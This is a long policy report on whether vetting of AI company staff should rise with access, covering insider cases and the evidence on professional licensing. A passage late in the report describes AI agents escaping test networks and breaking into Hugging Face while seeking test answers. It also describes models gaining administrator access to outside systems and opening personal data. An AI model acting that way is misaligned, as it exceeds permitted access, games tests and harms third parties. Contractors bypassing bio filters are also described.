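# Licensing and Security Clearances for AI Developers: Should Vetting Rise with Access?

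## What it means to vet AI engineers by access level

Vetting is any inquiry into a person, before or during employment, that helps an employer or government decide whether to trust that person with access. Most employers do a little of it. Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face calls to do much more, with checks ranging from light for staff who have little access to extensive for those who can reach the company's most valuable or dangerous assets.

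Vetting AI engineers by access level borrows from two older institutions. Doctors and lawyers need a professional licence before taking on patients or clients, and officials need a security clearance before reading state secrets. In both cases, someone assesses a person and approves or rejects them, but the criteria differ.

The debate widened in October 2026, when US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports the reaction of Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, who sees weak federal oversight of AI companies and their foreign staff as a danger to the country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* had argued in July 2026 that the depth of a check should depend on the harm a person's access could cause, and it points out that the US government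 already grades its own posts this way.

### Who can reach what

An access level is a group of jobs whose holders can read, copy, change or switch off roughly the same things. AI companies publish little about their internal permissions, but press reports and the companies' own safety posts give enough detail to sort jobs roughly into five levels.

Office staff (recruiters, accountants, lawyers, salespeople) have no reason to open the company's code, but they see calendars, contracts and internal chat. Kremer argued that a spy can learn what a company is working on and who its partners are without touching the model. Internal chat can also contain technical details. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details of its GPT-4 model. According to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, OpenAI said the intruder had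 reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, office staff could read those details too.

Product engineers need source code to build the apps and services that customers use, but how much of it they can see varies. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could look into many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main repository does not contain the model weights.

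Researchers have broader access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's list of what its researchers use: model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. They also use unreleased models. A Just Security article notes that internal models are typically more capable and less constrained than public versions, and can produce sensitive information on demand. File access logs will miss that information, so the article recommends logging staff prompts and the model's outputs.

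People who test models for weapons or hacking ability try to draw out what the public version would refuse to give. A test of a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons could expose the tester to controlled information. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, says that the released models ship with classifiers, automatic filters that block activities such as malware development, while cyber evaluators and some early-access partners work with those safeguards reduced.

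The innermost band consists of the few people who can move model weights or disable a model's safeguards. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, explains that weights are attractive to steal because a thief can bypass the developer's protections and use the model's abilities at a fraction of the cost of training it.

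Outsiders can fall into the same access bands as employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that came to light in April 2026, in which a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential that lets a program call a model. They used it on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which they could use for roughly two weeks without its blocking filters for biology. Nobody took weights or reached customer data, but during that time the contractors had much the same access as Anthropic's weapons testers. Companies also invite outsiders in. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, is to place six people inside the company for four months with access to selected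 unreleased models.

Anthropic has classified insiders by their access. An earlier version of its safety policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, used "basic insider risk" for people without access to the systems that process model weights, and "sophisticated insider risk" for people who had such access or could request it temporarily. Any accurate classification has to count people who can request access along with those who already have it, because requiring permission offers little protection if a colleague can grant it in five minutes.

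### Licences, clearances and other checks

Five kinds of check come up in this debate, and writers often use their names loosely.

| Check | What it is | What the decision-maker wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Professional licence | Legal permission to practise an occupation, which a regulator gives for proven competence and good character and withdraws for misconduct | Competence, and character as it bears on the work |
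| Certification | A voluntary mark of competence; people without it may still practise | Competence |
| Background check | An employer's search of records such as identity documents, past jobs and criminal convictions | Character, so far as records show it |
| Security clearance | A government's decision that a named person may receive secret information up to a stated level | Loyalty, and exposure to pressure |
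| Reliability programme | Continuing medical, psychological and behavioural checks on people who handle dangerous material | Fitness for the work at present |

The case for a licence is that outsiders cannot judge a practitioner's expertise, and that applying it badly does damage. Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, a former solicitor, made this case for AI developers in the Law Gazette in late 2023, comparing them with surgeons and electricians. They added a reason unrelated to skill: a profession with its own duties gives junior members some footing to challenge their superiors. Their licence would cover anyone who develops AI systems in the course of business, regardless of how much access they have.

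A clearance starts with an assessment of the position, according to US government guidance reproduced by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI companies that expect attack by the most capable states. Officials assess the position's duties and the damage its holder could do, including damage to national security, and the result determines how deep an investigation the holder must undergo. Investigators then turn to the person, and Just Security lists foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability among the factors they weigh. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence takes six months to over a year. The paper adds that some clearances are open only to US citizens and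 that the standards on drug use may rule out or discourage some of the people a government would want.

Companies cannot grant security clearances, but they can run similar checks themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, distinguishes between extending the government's clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles and running "clearance-like" checks, which use parts of that process, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. Thiergart and colleagues propose clearance-like checks. Under their scheme of five sensitivity levels, every employee completes a disclosure form modelled on the government's questionnaire, and at the upper levels interviewers also question the candidate and referees about "character and reliability". They acknowledge in their draft that private vetting is inherently limited and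 that companies may need the government's help.

Reliability programmes differ from other forms of vetting mainly in when they assess a person. A licence or clearance records a judgement made at the time of the assessment. Continuous vetting narrows the gap by replacing a fresh investigation every few years with automated record checks throughout employment, but it can detect only what has been recorded. A reliability programme relies on doctors and supervisors who see the person at work.

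Applying all five checks to one engineer, who is brilliant, careless and loyal, shows how they differ. She passes any examination, so she gets the certificate, and she gets the licence too unless the examiners find a way to test for care. A licensing board would act against her, if at all, only after something had gone wrong. A background check finds nothing, because careless work rarely shows up in public records. Clearance investigators, who look hard at foreign ties and debts, would probably pass her too, unless an earlier employer had noted that she mishandled protected material. A reliability programme has the best chance of stopping her, since her supervisors watch how she works from week to week.

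She is a realistic example. Three people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees often altered the sandboxes (closed environments where researchers stress-test new models) and that nobody consistently tested those changes for security flaws. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it was building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections. With people like her, a company may well be better protected by a setting that nobody can switch off alone than by investigating their character.

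A patient spy in her place, competent and punctual with a clean record, would pass four of the five checks. Only the security clearance includes tools meant to detect him. The usual definition of an insider, anyone with authorised access who could misuse it deliberately or through carelessness, covers both of them. A company that says it "vets its staff" has therefore disclosed very little unless it specifies which check it means.

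### Licensing people and licensing companies

"Licensing AI" can also mean requiring a company to hold a permit to train or sell a model. Such rules place duties on the organisation. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes duties for a "covered developer", defined partly by spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework's list of critical safety incidents includes the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. If an engineer took the weights, the incident would be the company's, regardless of what anyone had known about the engineer.

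Governments can vet models as well as people. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* describes a US framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before release. Officials can examine the model without learning the names of the people who built it. Export law can also require a licence for a transfer of technology. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department temporarily required such a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models.

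None of this excludes rules for individuals. Turner and Goodman point to British finance, where regulators supervise both firms and certain individuals who work for them, and they want the same overlap for AI. One regulation can also cover both, since *From Principles to Rules* observes that regulation of a company may require it to take personnel security measures. Vetting would then be a condition of the company's permit, and the engineer would have no credential of her own to take to her next employer or for a regulator to withdraw if she behaved badly.

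### The argument in five premises

The case for vetting that rises with access comes down to five claims.

1. Some staff at frontier AI companies can do grave harm through their access.
2. The possible harm grows with access and with the capability of the model.
3. Vetting lowers the chance that a dangerous person holds access.
4. Companies can divide access so that few people need deep vetting.
5. The costs to staff, research and liberty are smaller than the harm that vetting avoids.

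The first two premises set out the stakes, and AI companies already partly accept them. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and said that such a model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Only staff and invited outsiders have access to a model during development. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced tighter protection of weights and restricted network and tool access for its more capable models. These measures control machines, however, and premise 2 alone does not establish that the vetting of people should increase in step with them.

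Premise 3 is worded modestly, as it needs to be. *AI Security Priorities* warns that ordinary background checks and identity verification may fail against skilled state agents. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) would let a company cite thorough vetting as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a risk is acceptably low. But it also holds that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk, because foreign agents are hard to catch. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require two authorised people for critical operations on protected models. So even if vetting lowers the chance of a bad outcome, it may not lower it by much. A good part of the argument depends on the size of that reduction, which is an empirical question.

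Premise 4 is attractive because it could spare most employees from vetting. *AI Security Priorities* cites a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, that makes reducing the number of authorised people a priority in itself. OpenAI's single repository shows how far daily practice can depart from that goal, though its separate, locked repositories show that dividing access is at least partly feasible. The obstacle is researchers' preference for working openly. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture, both to attract people and to help ideas spread.

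People will weigh the trade-off in Premise 5 differently. Turner and Goodman expect the benefits of a regulated profession to outweigh any slowdown in growth, though they offer no figures. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that AI leaders feel unable to give up speed for security, which suggests that a company acting alone would suffer most from delay.

A little algebra shows how the premises fit together. For one access level, let *d* be the chance that a person who would otherwise hold that access is dangerous, *v* the share of dangerous people whom the check keeps out, *H* the harm such a person would do, and *C* the full cost of checking one person, including delay, intrusion and the false positives, the harmless people whom the check marks as a risk. Vetting at that level is worth having when

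*d* × *v* × *H* > *C*.

Premises 1 and 2 are about *H*, premise 3 is about *v*, and premise 5 is about the whole comparison. Under premise 4, a company can accept a high *C* only where *H* is high. None of the premises includes *d*, because they concern what staff could do, not how many of them would do it. An advocate can reply that when *H* is a catastrophe, even a very small *d* is enough to justify vetting. The arithmetic is correct, but a very small *d* also means that nearly everyone the check flags will be harmless unless the check is extremely accurate, and each harmless person flagged adds to *C*.

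## The harm that people with access can do, and the cases so far

Premise 1, that some staff can do grave harm through their access, might be true even if nobody had done any yet. But one engineer has gone to prison for stealing an AI company's secrets, and others face accusations in court. Their cases give some idea of how much damage insiders have done and whether a check at hiring would have caught them.

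### Six kinds of insider

Two engineers with the same permissions may want quite different things, and a check that catches one may miss the other.

| Insider | What this person does | What a check at hiring could find |
|---|---|---|
| Spy | Takes or uses the job to pass information to a foreign state | A false identity or hidden ties to that state; little if the cover story is good |
| Thief | Takes secrets to a rival or to a company of their own | Earlier misconduct, if a past employer recorded it |
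| Saboteur | Damages models, data or safeguards | Earlier misconduct or threats, but no grievance that starts on the job |
| Careless employee | Exposes secrets or weakens protections by mistake | Very little, unless referees are frank |
| Employee under pressure | Gives in to threats or offers from a foreign state | Debts or other openings for pressure, but no pressure that comes later |
| Executive | Turns the company's own models to private ends | Little, since the security staff work for the executive |

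The last column has little in it mainly because of timing. A check at hiring works best against someone who applies under a false name, because the deception has already begun. Theft, sabotage and blackmail tend to begin later, once the employee has been in the job for some time.

Ahmad Abouammo joined Twitter's media partnerships team in November 2013. According to Courthouse News' *Man Accused of Helping Saudi Arabia Spy on Twitter Critics*, which summarises a 2020 indictment, he met a Saudi official at the office in May 2014, accepted a watch worth at least $20,000 from him that December, and then looked up the contact details of two critics of the Saudi government. A colleague, Ali Alzabarah, allegedly opened the private data of more than 6,000 users and fled to Saudi Arabia after managers confronted him. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent, among other counts.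 A background check at hiring could not have found his relationship with the official, because it began the following year. Twitter required staff to report gifts, but that rule depended on his honesty.

Fewer cases of sabotage have become public. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. Interns are among the staff many companies would vet least.

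An executive could misuse the company's models without stealing anything. He could have staff build a version that serves his own interests, or use an unreleased model to hack a rival, and his instructions might look like ordinary business. No AI company appears to have reported such a case, though most would find it hard to report one.

### Two engineers in the criminal courts

The best-documented thief is Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres that train its AI models. Between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than two thousand confidential pages describing Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as a single supercomputer. Over roughly the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese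 start-up and set about founding another, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The trade secrets concerned infrastructure rather than model weights, so a scheme that reserved deep vetting for people with access to the weights might well not have covered him.

ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, a report on his arrest in March 2024, says that the company did not receive an alert about his activity until December 2023, more than eighteen months after it began. He told an internal investigator that he had no intention of leaving, but soon afterwards he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google learned only after he resigned that he had presented his own company at an investor conference.

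In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, but Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he ruled the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, at the time, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over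 US AI trade-secret theft*.

Clearance investigators look for loyalty to another state, and in the August ruling the judge found too little evidence of that to support a conviction. The prosecution did prove theft, apparently for Ding's own business. A check in 2019 would have come three years too early to find it. Asking him each year about outside work might have helped more, but only if someone had verified his answers, because prosecutors say he hid both start-ups from Google.

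US sentencing guidelines base the range for theft largely on financial loss, so his range of zero to six months suggests that the court attributed little or no measurable loss to him. The documents may have had strategic value that the guidelines don't measure. Even so, the best-documented theft from a frontier AI company is weak evidence that insiders have already done grave harm.

The OpenAI case is still unproven. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, on 9 October 2026, and he has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI hired him in July 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), and he had earlier worked at Meta for five years. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in a conference room where executives held leadership meetings and briefed government officials. OpenAI's security staff found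 the device on 30 September. *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting, says they found it during a routine check. The company says it used AI to identify the person responsible, and according to the complaint, cameras recorded Alfozan near the room.

Prosecutors say that he had no authority to enter that room. They also allege that he used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. OpenAI has said it sees no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, most of the risk came from his ability to walk around the building and search internal documents, so grading him by the code he could open would have missed it.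 Recruiters and accountants can walk around the building too.

At a bail hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, on a device belonging to a Saudi engineer suspected of bugging the company's headquarters (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). Prosecutors wrote in a filing that month that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was making the recordings (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026). His lawyers deny that he has any special or covert ties to that government and describe him as an over-curious tinkerer.

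Alfozan is charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The week before the hearing, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, but at the hearing one of them said he had trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse, who ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

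A clearance investigation before he joined might have raised many questions. The Los Angeles Times found him listed as a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh, which he joined at around the time a Saudi prince became a partner there. On a recent podcast he talked about building expertise in the United States before eventually going home. But OpenAI could have learned much of this without an investigator, and rejecting him on those grounds would have meant rejecting many expatriate engineers who fit the same description and have never recorded anyone. Nobody has charged him with spying, so he can't yet be counted as a spy whom vetting missed.

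### Rivals, false names and pressure

Some people who want an AI company's secrets work for its competitors. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped train its chatbot Grok, alleging that he had taken trade secrets while preparing to join OpenAI. These are one side's claims in a civil suit. Even if they were all true, a security clearance would be an odd remedy, because taking secrets from one American company to another is not disloyalty to the country. Clearance investigators would hold an earlier breach of trust against an applicant, but so would any employer who heard about it.

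Applicants with false identities are a much better target for vetting. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing, before its shares began trading in November 2026, that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them. Anthropic's account of what had already happened matters more than its warning about the future, which would mean little by itself because companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such a filing. A careful identity check at hiring is the right tool against such applicants, and the company does not need the government's permission to run one.

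Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they join. A hiring check can at best show who looks vulnerable. The companies' recent spending suggests that they know this. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles watching its own staff, Constantin writes, citing the Financial Times. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and separate access rules in its offices. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab. Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, told Reuters that counter-intelligence recruitment is new at frontier AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and around $500,000.

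None of this shows that a theft of model weights would be catastrophic. But Anthropic stopped the first stage of training on a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of weights and intellectual property, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). It told investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Anthropic presumably accepted those risks because it believes a theft would be serious, and its decision is better evidence for premise 1 than either of the criminal cases. The decision is not specifically evidence about insiders, though, since stronger protection of the weights also keeps out hackers.

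### Who vets the chief executive?

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), The New York Times reported on 29 October 2026 that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Jensen Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang had run Nvidia, the chipmaker that supplies most of the AI industry, for 33 years. The woman was a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The *Roundup* also reports that on 8 November Huang acknowledged an affair with her in a message to employees, and Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him.

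Huang resigned on 12 November, after the Times reported a second alleged affair, this one with an Nvidia executive, and as the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had brought him back, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors.

The officials suspect the woman, and an affair is not a crime. But a relationship with a suspected foreign agent exposes a person to pressure, which would worry a clearance investigator. If an engineer with access to model weights had been in Huang's position, a company with strict vetting would probably have suspended that access while it investigated.

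Companies find it hard to impose security measures on the person in charge. Kathy Lavinder, a recruiter of security staff, told Reuters that "security teams don't have a veto" and that executives do what they want. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, estimated that about 90% of companies completely ignore the risk of a spy ensnaring an executive. His figure is a guess, but he has seen the problem from inside a closely guarded company.

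If the government made the decision, it would no longer rest with people whose careers depend on the chief executive. In Huang's case, however, US officials had formed the suspicion and the US president then lobbied for his return. A clearance would have given the government formal power to withhold sensitive information from him, but it might not have used that power against a man the president wanted in the job. The Nvidia affair suggests that vetting may be weakest for the people with the most access, who should face the strictest checks, whether the company or the government runs it.

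### Break-ins without a hostile employee

In 2026, AI systems caused serious security incidents without the involvement of a disloyal employee. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had escaped their test networks while looking for answers to a test, according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic reported in its filing for investors that four of its models had also reached outside computer systems during safety evaluations, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings and opened an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight.

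The outcome would have been the same if every engineer involved had held a Top Secret clearance. In Anthropic's case, an outside testing partner had left internet access on despite instructions to disable it. This matches the careless insider in the table, except that the mistake was made by a partner and not by the company's own staff. Here too, a locked setting would have been a better safeguard than any check on the person.

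Some intruders also get part of an insider's access without applying for a job, so nobody vets them. NDTV reports that in July, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached OpenAI's main code repository. They told OpenAI, which thanked them. Another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said in October that it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said that the data accessed included some business contact information and basic user account records. In both cases, the access lasted a few hours or days.

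The inequality for when vetting is worthwhile leaves out accidents and outside break-ins, so a company has to pay separately for defences against both, however well it vets its staff. Spending money and attention on personnel checks may leave less for isolating tests properly, and in 2026 poor isolation did more visible damage than hostile staff.

These incidents still support the case for vetting, because since July nobody can dismiss the danger by saying that the models are not capable enough. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were after the answers to a test. An employee who had a similar model with its safeguards off and wanted to attack a hospital or a power company could do far more harm than Ding did with two thousand pages of documents. No AI company has reported an employee who tried this, so premise 1 still rests more on what staff could do than on what they have done.

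## How doctors and lawyers are licensed, and what licences achieve

Premise 3, that vetting lowers the chance that a dangerous person holds access, has been tested longest in medicine and law. By 1900 most US states required doctors to hold a licence, and by 1928 nearly all inquired into the character of would-be lawyers. Both professions test competence as well as character, and researchers have studied how well each check works.

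### From the degree to the register

In the United States, each state licenses its own doctors and lawyers, so a doctor or lawyer who moves from Ohio to Texas usually needs a second licence. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council registers doctors for the whole country, while lawyers have separate regulators in England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland.

| Step | US doctor | US lawyer | UK doctor | Solicitor in England and Wales |
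|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Accredited medical school, usually four years after a first degree | Accredited law school, usually three years after a first degree | Approved medical degree, usually five or six years | A degree in any subject, or an equivalent |
| Examination | National exam in three parts | Bar exam, and in most states an ethics test | National assessment during the degree | National exam in two parts |
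| Supervised practice | One to three years of hospital residency before a full licence, depending on the state | None in most states | One year before full registration | Two years |
| Who can remove the person | State medical board | Usually the state's highest court | A tribunal separate from the investigators | Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal |

The bar exam takes two or three days (Gemignani, 2022, *The Other Bar Hurdle*). In most US states, a graduate who passes it and clears the character inquiry can take on a client alone the following week. New doctors, by contrast, must treat patients for years while senior colleagues watch, which gives a hospital far more evidence about them than any exam could.

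The character inquiry is mostly paperwork. Bar examiners ask applicants about their studies, convictions, past jobs, debts and mental health, and check some of the answers against official records. The burden is on applicants to prove that they are fit. In *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (Levin, 2014), law students reported spending between ten and forty hours gathering the information for Connecticut's form. Medical boards ask about convictions, health and any discipline in other states.

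Successful applicants go on a public register, and practising without being on it is generally an offence. In England, by contrast, only certain legal activities require authorisation, such as conducting litigation and appearing in most courts. Anyone may charge for legal advice, with a few exceptions such as immigration advice.

Once a doctor or lawyer is licensed, regulators mostly wait for complaints. When a patient, client, judge or colleague reports a practitioner, the regulator's staff investigate and either drop the matter or send it to a hearing. Penalties range from a reprimand to conditions on practice, suspension and removal from the register. British doctors must also revalidate, normally every five years, by showing the results of regular appraisals. American doctors and lawyers usually renew their licences by paying a fee and, in most states, taking some further training.

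### What makes a licence workable

Examiners need an agreed body of knowledge to test, because otherwise an exam would test their own opinions. Medicine has that agreement, at least on the basics. Two examiners in different states will agree, for example, on which drug doses are lethal. Law has statutes and precedents.

Regulators depend on complaints, so someone also has to notice the harm and know whom to blame. A client whose lawyer misses a filing deadline knows who is responsible. Tracing harm is harder in a hospital, where a dozen specialists may treat one patient. For the same reason, researchers struggle to measure whether licensing one of those specialists improved patients' health.

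AI engineers fit these conditions poorly. Hundreds of people may work on one model, and the people it harms will probably never have heard of any of them. Theft is easier to trace to an individual if the company keeps good access logs, but the company can then do the tracing itself, without a licensing board.

### Did licensing midwives save lives?

Early American midwifery came close to an ideal test of licensing. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns began licensing midwives, at different times. Most women gave birth at home, where a single doctor or midwife was responsible for mother and child. Childbirth was also dangerous enough for an improvement to show up in the statistics, with roughly 650 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births over the period.

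Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) used those differences in timing in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*. They compared the change in maternal deaths when a state introduced its law with the change over the same years in states that had not, allowing for factors such as the number of doctors, public-health spending and the quality of water and milk. Licensing reduced maternal mortality by 7% to 8%. Midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War, so if the whole improvement came among their patients, those women's risk fell by about 18%. The researchers also checked whether deaths from sepsis and tetanus outside childbirth had fallen at the same time, which would have suggested that hygiene was improving anyway. They concluded that better hygiene did not explain their result.

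Doctors had campaigned for these laws, blaming midwives for childbed fever, although studies at the time found that more mothers died under doctors' care than under trained midwives' care. Whatever the doctors' motives, the laws seem to have worked.

The result is strong evidence for a first licence in a dangerous trade that previously had no rules, but weaker evidence for adding requirements to a trade that already has them. Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier study of US Air Force recruits, which found that those from states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no better teeth than the others. It also found some evidence that basic dental work cost more in states with strict rules. The midwifery laws did not always require much either. Mississippi had no exam and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor when a birth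 went wrong.

### Higher prices and fewer workers

Today's licensing debate is mostly about less dangerous work. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied more than a million requests on an American website where customers hire painters, plumbers and other home-service workers. Workers could upload proof of a licence, which the website took a few days to verify before displaying a badge. Customers were no more likely to hire someone after the badge appeared, but a worker's first customer review clearly increased hiring.

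The researchers then scored the strictness of each state's rules for each occupation, using fees, exams, minimum ages and required experience. Rhode Island's rules for plumbers, who need five years of experience, two exams and $737 in fees, score one standard deviation above the average. Final prices were about 3% higher where strictness was one standard deviation higher, and 21% higher for jobs expected to cost more than $1,000. Customers did not give higher ratings or come back more often under stricter rules. Farronato and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in the version published four years later.

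The study is better evidence about prices than about safety, because customer ratings are a weak measure of safety. A homeowner may give five stars to a roofer whose work becomes dangerous years later. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed very rare but serious mistakes, which are the kind people fear from AI staff.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to weigh the costs and benefits together. They studied occupations that only some states license, of which there are many. Two states license loggers, for instance, and 43 license people who fish for a living, according to Clement (2020), in *The (negative) value of a job license*. Kleiner and Soltas used census survey data to compare states where a large share of an occupation's workers held licences with states where few did, after adjusting for general differences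 between states and between occupations.

Moving an occupation from unlicensed to fully licensed raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but reduced employment by 29%. Customers valued the work more highly, which offset about 80% of the price increase. Workers' higher pay offset only about 60% of the cost of the training the licence required. Overall, licensing reduced the occupation's surplus, the total benefit workers and customers get from trading with each other, by about 12%. Workers bore 70% of the loss and customers the rest.

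Kleiner and Soltas warn against applying their main results to doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. That may weaken the 12% as an argument against licensing AI engineers. When they extrapolated to universally licensed occupations, they estimated that a licence raised customers' willingness to pay by 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. Extrapolations are shaky, but this one is consistent with the midwifery study in suggesting that licences do more good in dangerous work. Their model also leaves out harm to third parties, which is almost the whole case for vetting AI engineers, since the people hurt by a stolen AI model would rarely be the company's paying customers.

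The 29% fall in employment is a more useful warning. A licence that reduced the supply of AI researchers by even a fraction of that would be expensive for companies, which compete hard for few candidates, and would probably affect newcomers most. Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing delays young workers' entry into an occupation by more than the extra schooling would explain.

### The record of character checks

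Competence exams are easier to defend than character checks. *Bar Admission*, a chapter on practice in Connecticut, describes the tests of legal knowledge as well supported by evidence and the character process as highly subjective. However, the character process is the part of licensing that matters for stopping spies or thieves.

The most careful test of it also comes from Connecticut. Levin, Zozula and Siegelman (2015), in *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry*, compared the application files of 1,343 lawyers with their later disciplinary records. According to Levin's 2014 article, the lawyers had joined the bar between 1989 and 1992, and the researchers followed them until 2009. They included every lawyer from those years who had later received a penalty and whose file survived, along with a random sample of the rest. About 2.4% of all the lawyers admitted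 in those years received a penalty, and the complaints that led to these penalties were filed, on average, almost eleven years after admission.

Some warning signs were more common in the applications of lawyers who were later disciplined. Of these lawyers, 24% had reported overdue debts, compared with 7% of the others, and 5.6% had reported criminal convictions, compared with 2.1%. But a conviction made no statistically significant difference once the researchers accounted for everything else in the file. Men were more likely to be disciplined than women, and graduates of lower-ranked law schools more likely than graduates of higher-ranked ones.

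The researchers then put all the information into a statistical model and predicted that a lawyer would be disciplined if the estimated chance was above 50%. This identified 2 of the 145 lawyers who had actually been disciplined. So few lawyers are ever disciplined that the 50% cut-off was hard to reach. A lower one would have identified more of them but also flagged more harmless applicants, as in any search for rare offenders.

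Even the signs that did predict trouble may have had little to do with character. Levin points out that graduates of lower-ranked schools more often work alone or in small firms, where a lawyer without office support is more likely to neglect a case or forget to return a call. Such lawyers also tend to come from poorer families and so have more debt, which means that an examiner who treats debt as a sign of dishonesty may be measuring poverty.

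The files also had gaps. None of the more than a thousand applicants had a recorded punishment for cheating at university, which is hard to believe. Honest applicants may therefore have looked worse on paper than dishonest ones. Research on police recruits suggests that examiners could make some use of such omissions, since officers who later faced discipline were more likely to have left gaps or inconsistencies in their accounts of their past. But examiners need a second source to catch a lie, and there is none for many of the questions on the form.

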